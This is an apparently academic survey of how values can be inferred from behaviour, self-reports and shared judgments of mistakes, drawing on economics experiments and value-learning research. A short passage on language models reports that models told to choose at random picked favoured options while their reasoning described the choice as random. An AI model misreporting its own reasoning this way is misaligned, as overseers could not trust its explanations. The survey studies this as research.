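Economists use known goals as well. Rawat and Rust point out that if a researcher can treat the reward as known, people's choices can reveal their beliefs instead. Their example is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), which studies where professional players aim their serves. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about each kind of serve (left, right or at the receiver's body): how likely it is to land in, and how likely it is to win the point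 if it does. In the terms used here, R is fixed and these beliefs are part of p.

If servers want to win and make few random errors, a server who uses all three directions must think them about equally good. Records of points show that the directions often are not equally good. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, if Djokovic did not adapt. They conclude that the players' main problem is wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not an inability to choose well given those beliefs.

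Even "winning" is ambiguous, because a server might try to win the whole game, the current point, or as much as possible from the current serve. The beliefs that best explain Nadal's serves to Federer imply that he would win 64% of his service games if we assume he plans for the whole game, and 81% if we assume he plans for each point. He actually won 79%. Across ten pairings of server and receiver, the whole-game version fitted best in one, the point version in four and the single-serve version in three. In the other two, a purely descriptive model did better than all three.

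Players may also want something besides winning. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses records from the same charting project to study how much risk servers take. A riskier serve misses more often but is also more likely to win the point outright. Earlier economists had found that players do not strike the best balance, and had treated the shortfall as inefficiency. Dupuy assumes that players are perfect maximisers, so the shortfall has to come from their values. In this model they maximise

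P(winning the point) + δ × P(winning it in a rally),

where δ measures how much they care about winning through a rally. The average δ is about 1/3, which means that a point won in a rally is worth a third more to the player than one won by the serve alone. The estimate was positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76. Playing purely to win would raise a player's chance of winning a match by about 2.4 percentage points, and their expected prize money at a Grand Slam tournament by about $33,000.

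So a cautious serve is a mistake if we assume that players only want to win, but it shows a preference if we assume that they choose their serves well. Dupuy defends the second reading by noting that players talk about wanting to enjoy themselves, and that top players spend about 90% of their practice on rallies from the back of the court, although servers win roughly 45% of their points with unreturned serves. But players who were mistaken about what wins matches might practise in the same way. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe as preferences. Ivo Karlović, who was famous for his serve, gets a δ of 1.19, which would mean that he valued a point won in a rally more than twice as much as one won by the serve alone, and that he gave up about $133,000 per tournament to play more rallies.

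Both studies could be partly right, since they concern different decisions. But if aiming in some directions leads to longer rallies, a preference for long rallies would also affect where players aim, and some of what Anderson and colleagues attribute to players' beliefs would come from their values.

### Knowing the value of one option

A weaker version of the known-reward assumption fixes the reward for only one action in each situation. This is enough to determine all the other rewards if the planner is noisily rational and the observer knows how the person weighs the future and how actions change the world. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that applied this assumption to records of people reading serialised fiction. Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero, inferred how much readers valued each episode, and used the results to work out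 where a publisher should charge.

Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can still fit behaviour perfectly while its rewards are wrong. For example, suppose someone reading a story reads on 90% of the time, and ignore any later consequences. With the noise at its standard level, reading on is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units, more than stopping. Let 0 be the value of never having started. If stopping is also worth 0, reading on is worth 2.2 and the story is a pleasure. The person would behave the same way if stopping felt bad enough to be worth −3, but reading on would then be worth −0.8 and they would have been better off without the story.

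### Hard cases

Addiction is difficult for all of these assumptions. If a person smokes every day but says they want to quit, the near-optimality assumption favours the conclusion that they want to smoke, because they would then be getting what they want. The shared-planner assumption can make the problem worse. If the observer learns how this person plans from their shopping and their journeys to work, where craving plays no part, the learned planner will not include craving, and smoking will again look like something they value. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The observer could instead learn the planner from tasks that involve cigarettes, but it would first need to know what the smoker wants in those tasks, which is what it is trying to infer.

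The assumption that people are near-optimal also fails in tasks that nobody does well. Tennis professionals have coaches, years of practice and a lot of money at stake, and still seem to fall well short of their best strategy. Better serve directions would have raised the chance of winning a service game by about 15% in relative terms for the most elite pairings, and by 26% across all 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface, with weaker servers having more to gain. Anderson and colleagues cite similar findings about baseball pitchers' choice of pitch and American football teams' decisions on fourth down. An observer who assumed that all these people were close to optimal would have to invent other goals to explain their choices. Known rewards are more useful here, because if we are sure of the goal, we can learn about the planner from poor performance.

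What we learn about a planner in one setting may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems whose goal is known, who choose optimally, and who correctly predict the effects of their decisions in the setting where we observe them. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments whose results depend on blood pressure. Two beliefs about how the body works fit everything observed so far, but they differ for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Under one belief, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. We therefore cannot tell from the system's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for these patients. The argument does not depend on the agent being a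 machine, so the same problem could arise when we observe a person on tasks with known goals.

The most damaging failure comes from being wrong about a goal that seemed obvious. Chess is a standard example of a task with a known reward, since players want to win. But suppose a father loses to his small daughter on purpose. An observer who assumes he wants to win will infer that his planning favours bad moves. If the observer then watches him play seriously against a friend, and assumes he plans in the same way, they will conclude that he is trying to lose. A mistake about the known reward has therefore brought back the sign reversal that the known-reward assumption was supposed to rule out. Observing more tasks would help if the observer's other guesses about his goals were right, but his behaviour cannot show which guesses are right.

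## Shared human judgments of what counts as a mistake

Most adults who watched a father lose at chess to his small daughter would guess that he was letting her win, although his moves fit other readings equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how such guesses are possible if behaviour cannot reveal values. Their answer suggests another source of normative assumptions:

1. People routinely attribute values and errors to one another.
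2. These attributions often agree.
3. Behaviour alone cannot produce the agreement, because underdetermination affects human observers as much as machines.
4. People must therefore share assumptions about human psychology that go beyond what they observe.
5. A machine that learns values could adopt the same assumptions.

### What agreement shows

People attribute values to each other, sometimes very consistently. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues in which participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, someone who takes that sweet and gives up two others seems to like it more than someone who had no alternative. The average ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a calculation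 that treats the chooser as noisily rational and applies Bayes' rule. However, averages hide disagreement between individuals, and observers in the restaurant experiments of Evans and colleagues split almost evenly over one case.

Bayes' rule lets us infer shared assumptions from agreement. Suppose two observers watch someone who smokes every day and says they want to quit, and both conclude that the person is twice as likely to be giving in to temptation as to be smoking willingly. If both explanations predict what the observers saw equally well, the observations don't change the odds, so both observers must have started at two to one.

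This does not tell us where the starting odds came from. Armstrong and Mindermann write that people do not learn the shared assumptions from observation, but children constantly hear adults say that somebody didn't mean it or will be sorry later. Children can learn to predict these judgments much as they learn grammar, and so could a machine. But observing that people call something a mistake does not establish that it is one.

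A machine that relied on shared human judgments of mistakes would reject the sign reversal, because people do not think that their neighbours want the opposite of everything they pursue. It would also reject the interpretation that people intend every slip. These judgments would help much less with estimating the size of an error, since few people have a view on how many dollars a given bias adds to a price.

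### Three versions of anchoring

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong varies the anchoring experiment to try to work out what the shared assumptions contain. In the usual version, hearing an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. Suppose hearing a high number instead of a low one raises the average offer for a bottle of wine from $20 to $30 (these prices are invented). Armstrong has yet to hear anyone argue that people really value owning things at prices close to numbers they have recently heard.

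In Armstrong's second version, the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and Armstrong would bet that the complimented buyers would pay more. In the third, the seller does the same, but the buyers know that the whole exchange, including their offers, will be broadcast to the world. Suppose the difference in price is $10 in each version. Armstrong would call that difference a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second.

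The shift in price is the same, so the difference between these verdicts must come from a view about what people care about. We assume that people care about being insulted, and care more when it happens in public, but we don't assume that they care about a random number. Armstrong traces this to the stories we tell about ourselves, in which we have a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many small, separate preferences. When a small preference has no connection to the rest, we tend to call it a quirk or a compulsion and feel we could lose it without changing who we are.

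These are thought experiments, and the verdicts are Armstrong's own. Someone else might say that a buyer who pays $10 more after a compliment has fallen for a sales trick, or that fear of looking mean on camera distorts what the wine is worth to them. Armstrong admits that his account is vague and that different people and cultures would judge such cases very differently.

The example supports a more general claim, that rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter, or shouldn't. Let w(c) be the most a person will pay in circumstances c. Consistency requires that

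w(c) = w(c′) whenever c and c′ differ only in ways that do not matter.

Logic can require people to have the same preferences in equivalent situations, but it can't determine which differences between situations to ignore. If every difference matters, no two situations are equivalent, so nobody can be inconsistent and whatever people do is what they want. If no difference matters, it is a mistake to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch. Most of what we call rationality depends on ignoring some differences but not others, and people have to decide which ones.

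A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point about *money pumps*, which economists and philosophers use to show that certain preferences are irrational. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something they prefer. After three swaps they have the item they started with and $3 less, and a trader could repeat this until the person ran out of money. But if they enjoy each swap more than they would enjoy the dollar, they have paid for entertainment. Similarly, an observer who did not know that people enjoy coffee might think cafes were pumping money out of their customers. A money pump therefore shows irrationality only if the person does not care about the swapping itself, and the commenter thought this premise had to come from psychology.

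### Letting people judge their own choices

An observer's list of what doesn't matter may differ from the chooser's. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore asked choosers to judge their own choices. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, chose between lotteries for real money.

Before seeing any lotteries, each subject looked at 18 general rules, shown as patterns of coloured circles. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, which says that someone who picks A over B and B over C will pick A over C. Another six reversed these axioms, so that the same person would get C over A. The rest were meaningless distractors. Subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries that had provoked violations of the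 axioms in earlier studies. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85% of subjects selected each axiom and about 10% selected each reversed one, so they were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. But wanting to follow an axiom did not help subjects follow it. Those who had selected an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The table shows how subjects dealt with the conflicts. The rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and because some subjects made other changes.

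| Rule the subject had selected | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing a rejected option changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
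| Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of exceeding any amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed axioms | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the subjects' own standards. They assume that a revised choice is a better guide to what someone wants because the person has more information when making it. This seems reasonable for the rules of consistency, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, since subjects usually changed their choices and rarely gave up the rule.

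The dominance results are harder to interpret. Anyone who prefers more money to less has reason to follow the dominance rule, and it was the most popular of the six. Yet subjects left about half of their violations unchanged. They are unlikely to have wanted the worse lottery, so a choice that survives review may still be a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people found it harder to see how a rule applied when it involved mixtures of lotteries, and that they got tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

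Changing a choice is not always good evidence of a mistake either. In a follow-up, 500 people did a shorter version online that tested only independence. Those who had selected this axiom changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and dropped it in 24%. For those who had selected its opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%. So people changed their choices to fit a senseless rule as readily as a sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that online participants probably paid less attention, but the result means that a revision may reflect which rule somebody happened to pick earlier rather than what they value.

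More reflective people did not favour the independence axiom either. Participants who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking dropped the axiom about as often as they changed their choices (30% and 27%), while those who scored below average changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% and 17%).

### Where judgments differ

Independence has divided decision theorists since the early 1950s, when the French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which many people violate it. In a common version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. If u(x) is the value to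 them of x million dollars, and they weigh each value by its probability, the first choice implies

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second implies the reverse. The two options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Independence says that this shared part doesn't matter. Someone who would be crushed to miss out on a certain million, but not to lose a long shot, might reply that it does.

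Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice rules out this pattern, fell into it himself when he first met the problem. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same by giving 29 people problems of this kind, with no money at stake, and then presenting arguments about the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the results as evidence that people within one culture disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may contradict their earlier judgement after hearing an argument. Such changes of mind were uncommon, though, as Nielsen and Rehbeck note.

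Nielsen and Rehbeck's overall results seem to conflict with Slovic and Tversky's, but their results for independence alone do so much less clearly. Their subjects had chosen the independence rule for themselves, yet 63% of violations of it ended with the original lottery choices unchanged. The experiments also tested different things. Slovic and Tversky's subjects heard arguments about particular problems from an experimenter, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's had endorsed a rule in the abstract, which is a kind of meta-preference. People may widely agree on a principle but still disagree about whether it should decide a particular case.

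Cultures also differ in how they explain behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller asked Americans and Indians to explain the same behaviour. American adults referred more to the person's general dispositions, and Indian adults more to the circumstances. Explanations also varied with age, and Miller attributed these patterns to different cultural conceptions of the person, not to differences in information or cognitive ability. If so, people learn some of their shared assumptions from those around them, and a machine would have to choose whose assumptions to adopt. The study does not directly show that the two groups would infer different reward functions, because explaining an act by someone's character is not the same as attributing a value to them. But an observer who looks to dispositions will probably be quicker to infer a lasting preference from an act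 than one who looks to circumstances.

Even one person's judgements can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that any decomposition also contains information about whoever made it, including their culture, their personality and how someone presented the issue to them.

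### From shared to correct

Even perfect agreement would not show that the shared assumptions were true. Suppose ten judges each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a choice was a mistake, and all ten give the same answer. If the prior odds were even and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to one. If all ten took their opinion from the same source, the odds are only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to one. If people agree because they share assumptions, as the argument from agreement holds, their errors are not independent, and many people agreeing may provide little more evidence than one person's judgment.

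Some assumptions that people share are wrong. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted how others would choose between gambles. Their predictions were closer to risk-neutral than the actual choices, whether those choices avoided risk or sought it. Anyone can check for these errors by observation because they are about behaviour. Errors about which behaviour goes against a person's values would be harder to find.

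Liu and colleagues interpret such results as showing that people think others are more rational than they are. This interpretation partly assumes what a value learner is trying to find out. They treat choosing the option with the highest average payoff as rational, but a person who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 may simply dislike risk. The prediction that the person will gamble is wrong whether we attribute that dislike to their values or to their planner.

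One reason to trust shared judgements anyway is that people resemble each other. Someone who has struggled with a craving may recognise it in others. Agreement would then be evidence of correctness and not just of common upbringing, but only if people understand their own cases well enough to generalise from them. But if normative assumptions define a person's values, as Armstrong thinks, shared assumptions cannot be wrong about those values. Disagreement is then a bigger problem, because two cultures with different assumptions would be defining the person's values differently, and neither could be mistaken.

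### Language models as a source of these judgments

Developers train language models on text in which people praise, excuse and criticise one another, so the models might have learned the shared assumptions without anyone writing them down. Liu and colleagues tested this with models from 2024. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about the 47 choices of sweets, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human one. The correlation was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks, and 0.65 for sweets when the model answered without reasoning.

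GPT-4o was much worse at predicting what people do. Liu and colleagues tested it on 9,831 choices between gambles from an existing dataset. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option that had the higher average payoff, but GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94. When the researchers asked the model to predict monkeys' choices, its answers came closer to the human choices. The model seems to have learned how people interpret one another, including their tendency to expect others to calculate more than they do.

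Later work found similar errors in other settings. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) examines a game in which players guess a number and try to come closest to some fraction, such as two-thirds, of the average guess. Perfect reasoners would all choose 0, but if the average is 36, the winning number is 24 and a player who chose 0 does badly. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logically their human opponents would reason. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models that stood in for participants in business experiments showed the same biases as people, such as overreacting to changes when demand was stable and underreacting when it was unstable. But on average, the models' decisions were closer to the optimum than people's.

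Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer more like humans on questions about preferences, while on questions about beliefs the advanced large models often give the rational answer. This could help detect mistakes if it meant that models correct people's errors of fact and leave their tastes alone. But the experiments tested only the models' own answers, and a model can give the same answer as a person for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 recent models choices between standard and premium products. Like people, every model was more likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described as a treat rather than as routine. Economists explain this effect in people by saying that a treat draws more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description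 that could be tested showed both changes. A model that agrees with people about familiar cases may therefore disagree with them about an unfamiliar one.

A model's own preferences may also affect its verdicts. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to choose between activities at random but tended to pick the one they favoured. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned this and usually described the choice as random or as the best attempt at randomness. A designer who used such a model to separate people's values from their mistakes could not rely on its explanations to reveal a bias.

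*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which has a language model estimate the probability D that a bias affected a human judgement, comes closest to using a model in this way. The weight of that judgement in training becomes

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets the point at which the weight falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The method improved the trained models even when the simulated raters favoured the biased answer three times out of four.

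The tests used questions about known biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, where the researchers already knew which answer to count as unbiased. These questions are closer to Armstrong's random number example than to his example of insults and compliments. Even so, the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to calibrate the model's verdicts, because for some biases it systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. They reversed its verdicts for those biases, which they could identify only from the labels.

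## Self-reports and stated values as privileged evidence

Bystanders and language models judge a person's mistakes from the outside. A designer could instead ask the person what they value and give the answer more weight than the rest of their behaviour.

The weak version of this assumption is that people are more likely to say they value something if they do than if they do not. Take a person who smokes every day and says they want to quit. Suppose 80% of smokers who value quitting would say they want to quit, and 20% of smokers who do not value it would say the same. The statement then multiplies the odds that this person values quitting by 0.8/0.2 = 4. An observer who started at even odds would reach 80%, and other evidence could still lower that figure. On the strong version, the report overrides behaviour whenever the two conflict, so R favours quitting and every cigarette counts as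 a mistake, however many the person smokes.

Neither version follows from recording more behaviour, because speech is part of the policy and every decomposition predicts the same words. Observing smokers could not establish the 80% and the 20% either, because the observer would first need to know which smokers value quitting. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, note that factual questions have a true answer for each individual, unlike questions of opinion. A researcher can compare the number of cigarettes somebody reports with their receipts, but has no similar record of whether they want to quit. Trusting reports therefore means assuming that the part of p that turns R into speech tends to produce true descriptions of R.

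This assumption counts heavily against the sign reversal, under which people would nearly always say they want the opposite of what they do want. It also counts against the reading in which people want nothing and act from habit. It leaves most of R undetermined, because nobody has described the value of every situation, and few people can say how much more they want one thing than another. The strong version also fails in ordinary cases. For example, it would lead us to infer that a guest who praises an awful dinner out of politeness wants the same dinner again.

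### What rational choice leaves open

Economists have traditionally preferred to learn what people value from their choices rather than their statements, because choices have more consequences. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that even if people never make mistakes, their choices are not enough to show which situations (the sets of options they face) leave them better off.

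Let h(x|X) be how happy someone is when they choose x from the set X. A rational person picks the x with the highest h(x|X). If we add a number k(X) to the happiness of every option in X, using a different number for each set, the ranking within each set stays the same, so the person chooses exactly as before. But we can pick these numbers to make any set the one where the person is happiest, so we can't infer from their choices within sets which set is best for them.

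Letting people choose between situations does not always solve this problem. Experiments suggest that most people would rather get $11 while a stranger gets $25 than have both get $10. Here are two people who would both choose this way, with invented levels of happiness.

| | Chooses $11, stranger gets $25 | Chooses $10 each | Gets $10 each without a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not envious | 8 | 3 | 6 |
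| Envious, but hates to hurt others | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The first person is better off with the choice, and the second is better off without it. Suppose we ask the second person whether they would like us to impose the equal split. They say no, because saying yes would cost the stranger $15, which is what they would feel bad about. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives a similar case of someone who shares a prize out of guilt and would be happier if somebody else imposed the selfish split.

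Economists usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that happiness with an option does not depend on what else was available. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often good enough, but no set of choices could establish it, whereas self-reports can provide some evidence. In a 1989 survey by Loewenstein and colleagues, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement if the other side got more, even when their own share stayed the same. That makes the envious person in the table more plausible than choices alone would suggest. Kőszegi and Rabin criticise earlier papers, including one of Rabin's own, for treating choices as the more reliable evidence.

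### Combining choices with assumptions and reports

Kőszegi and Rabin still want to use choices as evidence. They propose learning a person's beliefs from choices where it is obvious what the person wants, which amounts to the known-reward assumption. Their example shows how much can be learned this way.

A woman bets on a fair coin. We assume that she prefers more money to less and that money is worth the same to her however the coin lands. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If she cares about the average payoff and thinks heads has probability q, then

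85q + 120(1 − q) > 120q + 90(1 − q),

which means q is below 6/13, or about 0.46. After three tails she does the reverse, and when she has seen no flips she takes the bet with the higher total. She apparently believes that after a run of one result the other is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

Next she bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Given what we know about her beliefs, the more likely explanation is that she wants oranges and expects tails. Someone who insisted that she makes no mistakes might instead conclude that a run of heads makes her want less fruit. If she thinks tails has a two-thirds chance, she must value an orange more than twice as much as an apple.

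We can also say which situations are better for her. Suppose that after the three heads she could bet on the same coin as before or on a fresh coin with slightly worse terms, where one bet pays $120 and $89 and the other pays $84 and $120. She would pick a bet worth $102.50 on average on the old coin and one worth $104.50 on the fresh coin, so she is better off with the fresh coin. She might well choose the old one, though, because its stakes are higher and she thinks she can predict it.

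We can infer a preference, a mistake and a difference in well-being from these choices, but only by relying on the assumption about money. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that one could reproduce all of this, including the conclusion about the two coins, by supposing that she makes no mistakes and enjoys having more at stake on tails after a run of heads. They reject this alternative because it is contrived and does not help predict what she will do next.

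Reports of happiness can help when it is unclear whether a choice was a mistake. It is better to compare everyone in one situation with everyone in another, because people who chose differently in the same situation probably wanted different things to begin with. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 study in which Gruber and Mullainathan found that people who were statistically likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. If that is right, the taxes may do these people good, whether smoking is a mistake or they would just rather not have cigarettes within easy reach.

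Using reported happiness as evidence still requires assuming that it tracks well-being, and that it does so equally in both places. Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that anyone can yet measure happiness with confidence. Bernheim goes further and thinks that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.

### When reports and choices part

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices *revealed* preferences and the preferences people describe *stated* preferences. The strong assumption changes the answer only when the two conflict, so it matters a good deal how often that happens.

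Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people. The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, members of a nationally representative telephone sample, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 with six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. Across all 13 scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The table gives the results for the two jobs, excluding students who expected to be equally happy in either.

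| Happier with | Would choose | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sleep | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Income | Income | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Sleep | Income | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Income | Sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The disagreements nearly all go in the same direction. In all seven scenarios that involved a choice between money and something else, people favoured money more when they said what they would choose than when they said what would make them happier. The gap was widest for students deciding between a subject they loved and a practical career. Of those who expected a difference, 35% thought they would be happier following their interest but would choose the career, and only 3% the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers, so the method does not produce large gaps by itself.

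Only 7% of the students said that any conflict in their answers between what they would choose and what would make them happier was an error. Their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status all helped to predict their choices, even after accounting for their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people may knowingly trade some happiness for other things. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues, who found similar gaps, interpret them as mistakes in which people give too much weight to whatever is easy to count. The students' answers are compatible with both views.

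Both columns of answers are also self-reports, since nobody took a job. A rule that reports override choices therefore cannot settle the case of a student who reports both that music would make them happier and that they would choose law. The designer has to decide which question counts, and that decision is much of the normative assumption.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter users said they wanted to see with what the platform's algorithm chose for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, sharing and lingering, which amounts to treating engagement as revealed preference. In February 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent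 tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and self-reports conflicted for political tweets, as they did in Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender, though the gap on Twitter was much smaller. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological timeline would be rated higher than one chosen by the algorithm about 55% of the time.

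Milli and colleagues also worked out what users would have seen if the ten tweets they said they wanted most had come first. This timeline contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers warn that they had only about twenty tweets per user to rank, half of them picked by the algorithm, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The result is still a reason to doubt that people's stated preferences are wiser than their clicks. It matters less if the aim is only to learn what people value, because some people may value hearing their opponents criticised.

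### Lies, and questions that shape their answers

People lie about what they want, and often do not know what they want. One could try to teach a machine to spot unreliable statements by giving it a database of labelled lies and half-truths. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that the labels are themselves human testimony. Someone who falsely says they are not racist can just as easily label that statement true. If other people supply the labels, the machine uses the biases of some people to assess the biases of others.

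Armstrong suggests that people should first pick out the emotions and stories about themselves that they think important, and train the machine to recognise them. The machine would interpret people's answers and ask its own questions only after this training. He grants that this still relies on humans answering questions, and he has little more than a hunch that it would be less likely to go badly wrong. But it would let people decide the categories before the machine drew any conclusions.

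Honest answers can depend on the order of the questions. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said that communist reporters should be allowed to work in the United States. The figure was 73% among those who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters. In a 1947 study that Schuman and Ludwig later analysed, 23% of Americans accepted political donations by labour unions when that question came first, and 16% did when it followed one about businesses. Support for donations by businesses rose from about 14% when that question came first to 24% when it came second.

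Stark and colleagues repeated the donations experiment as part of a study of 25,640 people in 12 countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, support for business donations rose by roughly four to six percentage points when the question came second. They found no reliable change in Germany, Norway or Sweden, where people already judged unions and businesses much alike. In Germany, the order of a different pair of questions had a large effect. Support for legal abortion when a married woman wants no more children was about 21 points lower if people had just considered a case of serious birth defects.

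Such results are often taken to show that people have no settled opinion to report. Schuman and Ludwig suggested instead that, in the case of the donations, the second question reminds people of a norm of even-handedness. Respondents who hold that norm but had not thought of it may describe their values more accurately when they answer the second question. Or they may just not want the interviewer to think they are unfair. To treat one order as the right one, a designer needs a view about which considerations people should have in mind when they answer, and a survey cannot supply that view.

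### How far checking helps

Defenders of self-reports can ask more than once, in private and in different words. This removes some errors and not others. If each report misses the truth by a shared bias b plus independent random error with variance σ², the average of n reports has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Repeating the question shrinks only the second term. With b = 1 and σ² = 4, going from one report to a hundred reduces the error from 5 to 1.04, but no number of reports would take it below 1. Answering in private reduces part of b, because people have less reason to please or impress anyone, but it doesn't affect what they hide from themselves. Changing the wording or the order can show that b differs between versions of a question, but not which version has b = 0.

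Benjamin and colleagues used several of these checks. They gave 230 students the survey twice and corrected for random error. After the correction, the students' own happiness predicted their choices more strongly, but purpose, control, family and status still mattered. Changing the order of the questions affected the estimates but not the main findings. When some people were asked only about choice and others only about happiness, the average gap between the two sets of answers was 7.4 percentage points, down from 10.8 when the same people answered both. Asking the same person both questions may therefore explain about a third of the original gap, but the rest is hard to attribute to the questionnaire.

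Predictions about oneself are easier to test. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who will later choose between candy and an apple, and who first decides which of the two will come with a penny. If they add the penny to the apple and then eat the candy, they have probably misjudged what they would do. This test detects poor self-knowledge without relying on testimony. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that it is harder to tell whether the person would be better off with the candy out of reach.

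Benjamin and colleagues note that temptation, social pressure and bargaining within a family can push real choices away from what someone prefers. In those cases, a hypothetical answer may be better evidence of that preference because nothing depends on it.

### Interviews by AI systems

Survey respondents all get the same questions, whereas a language model can ask follow-up questions or infer values from conversation about other things. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) assumes that people are not fully aware of their own values, and proposes having them play role-playing games and explain their decisions. A language model acting as an anthropologist would then write a moral profile of each player, which could approximate how the player would reason about new cases if the model represents the player properly.

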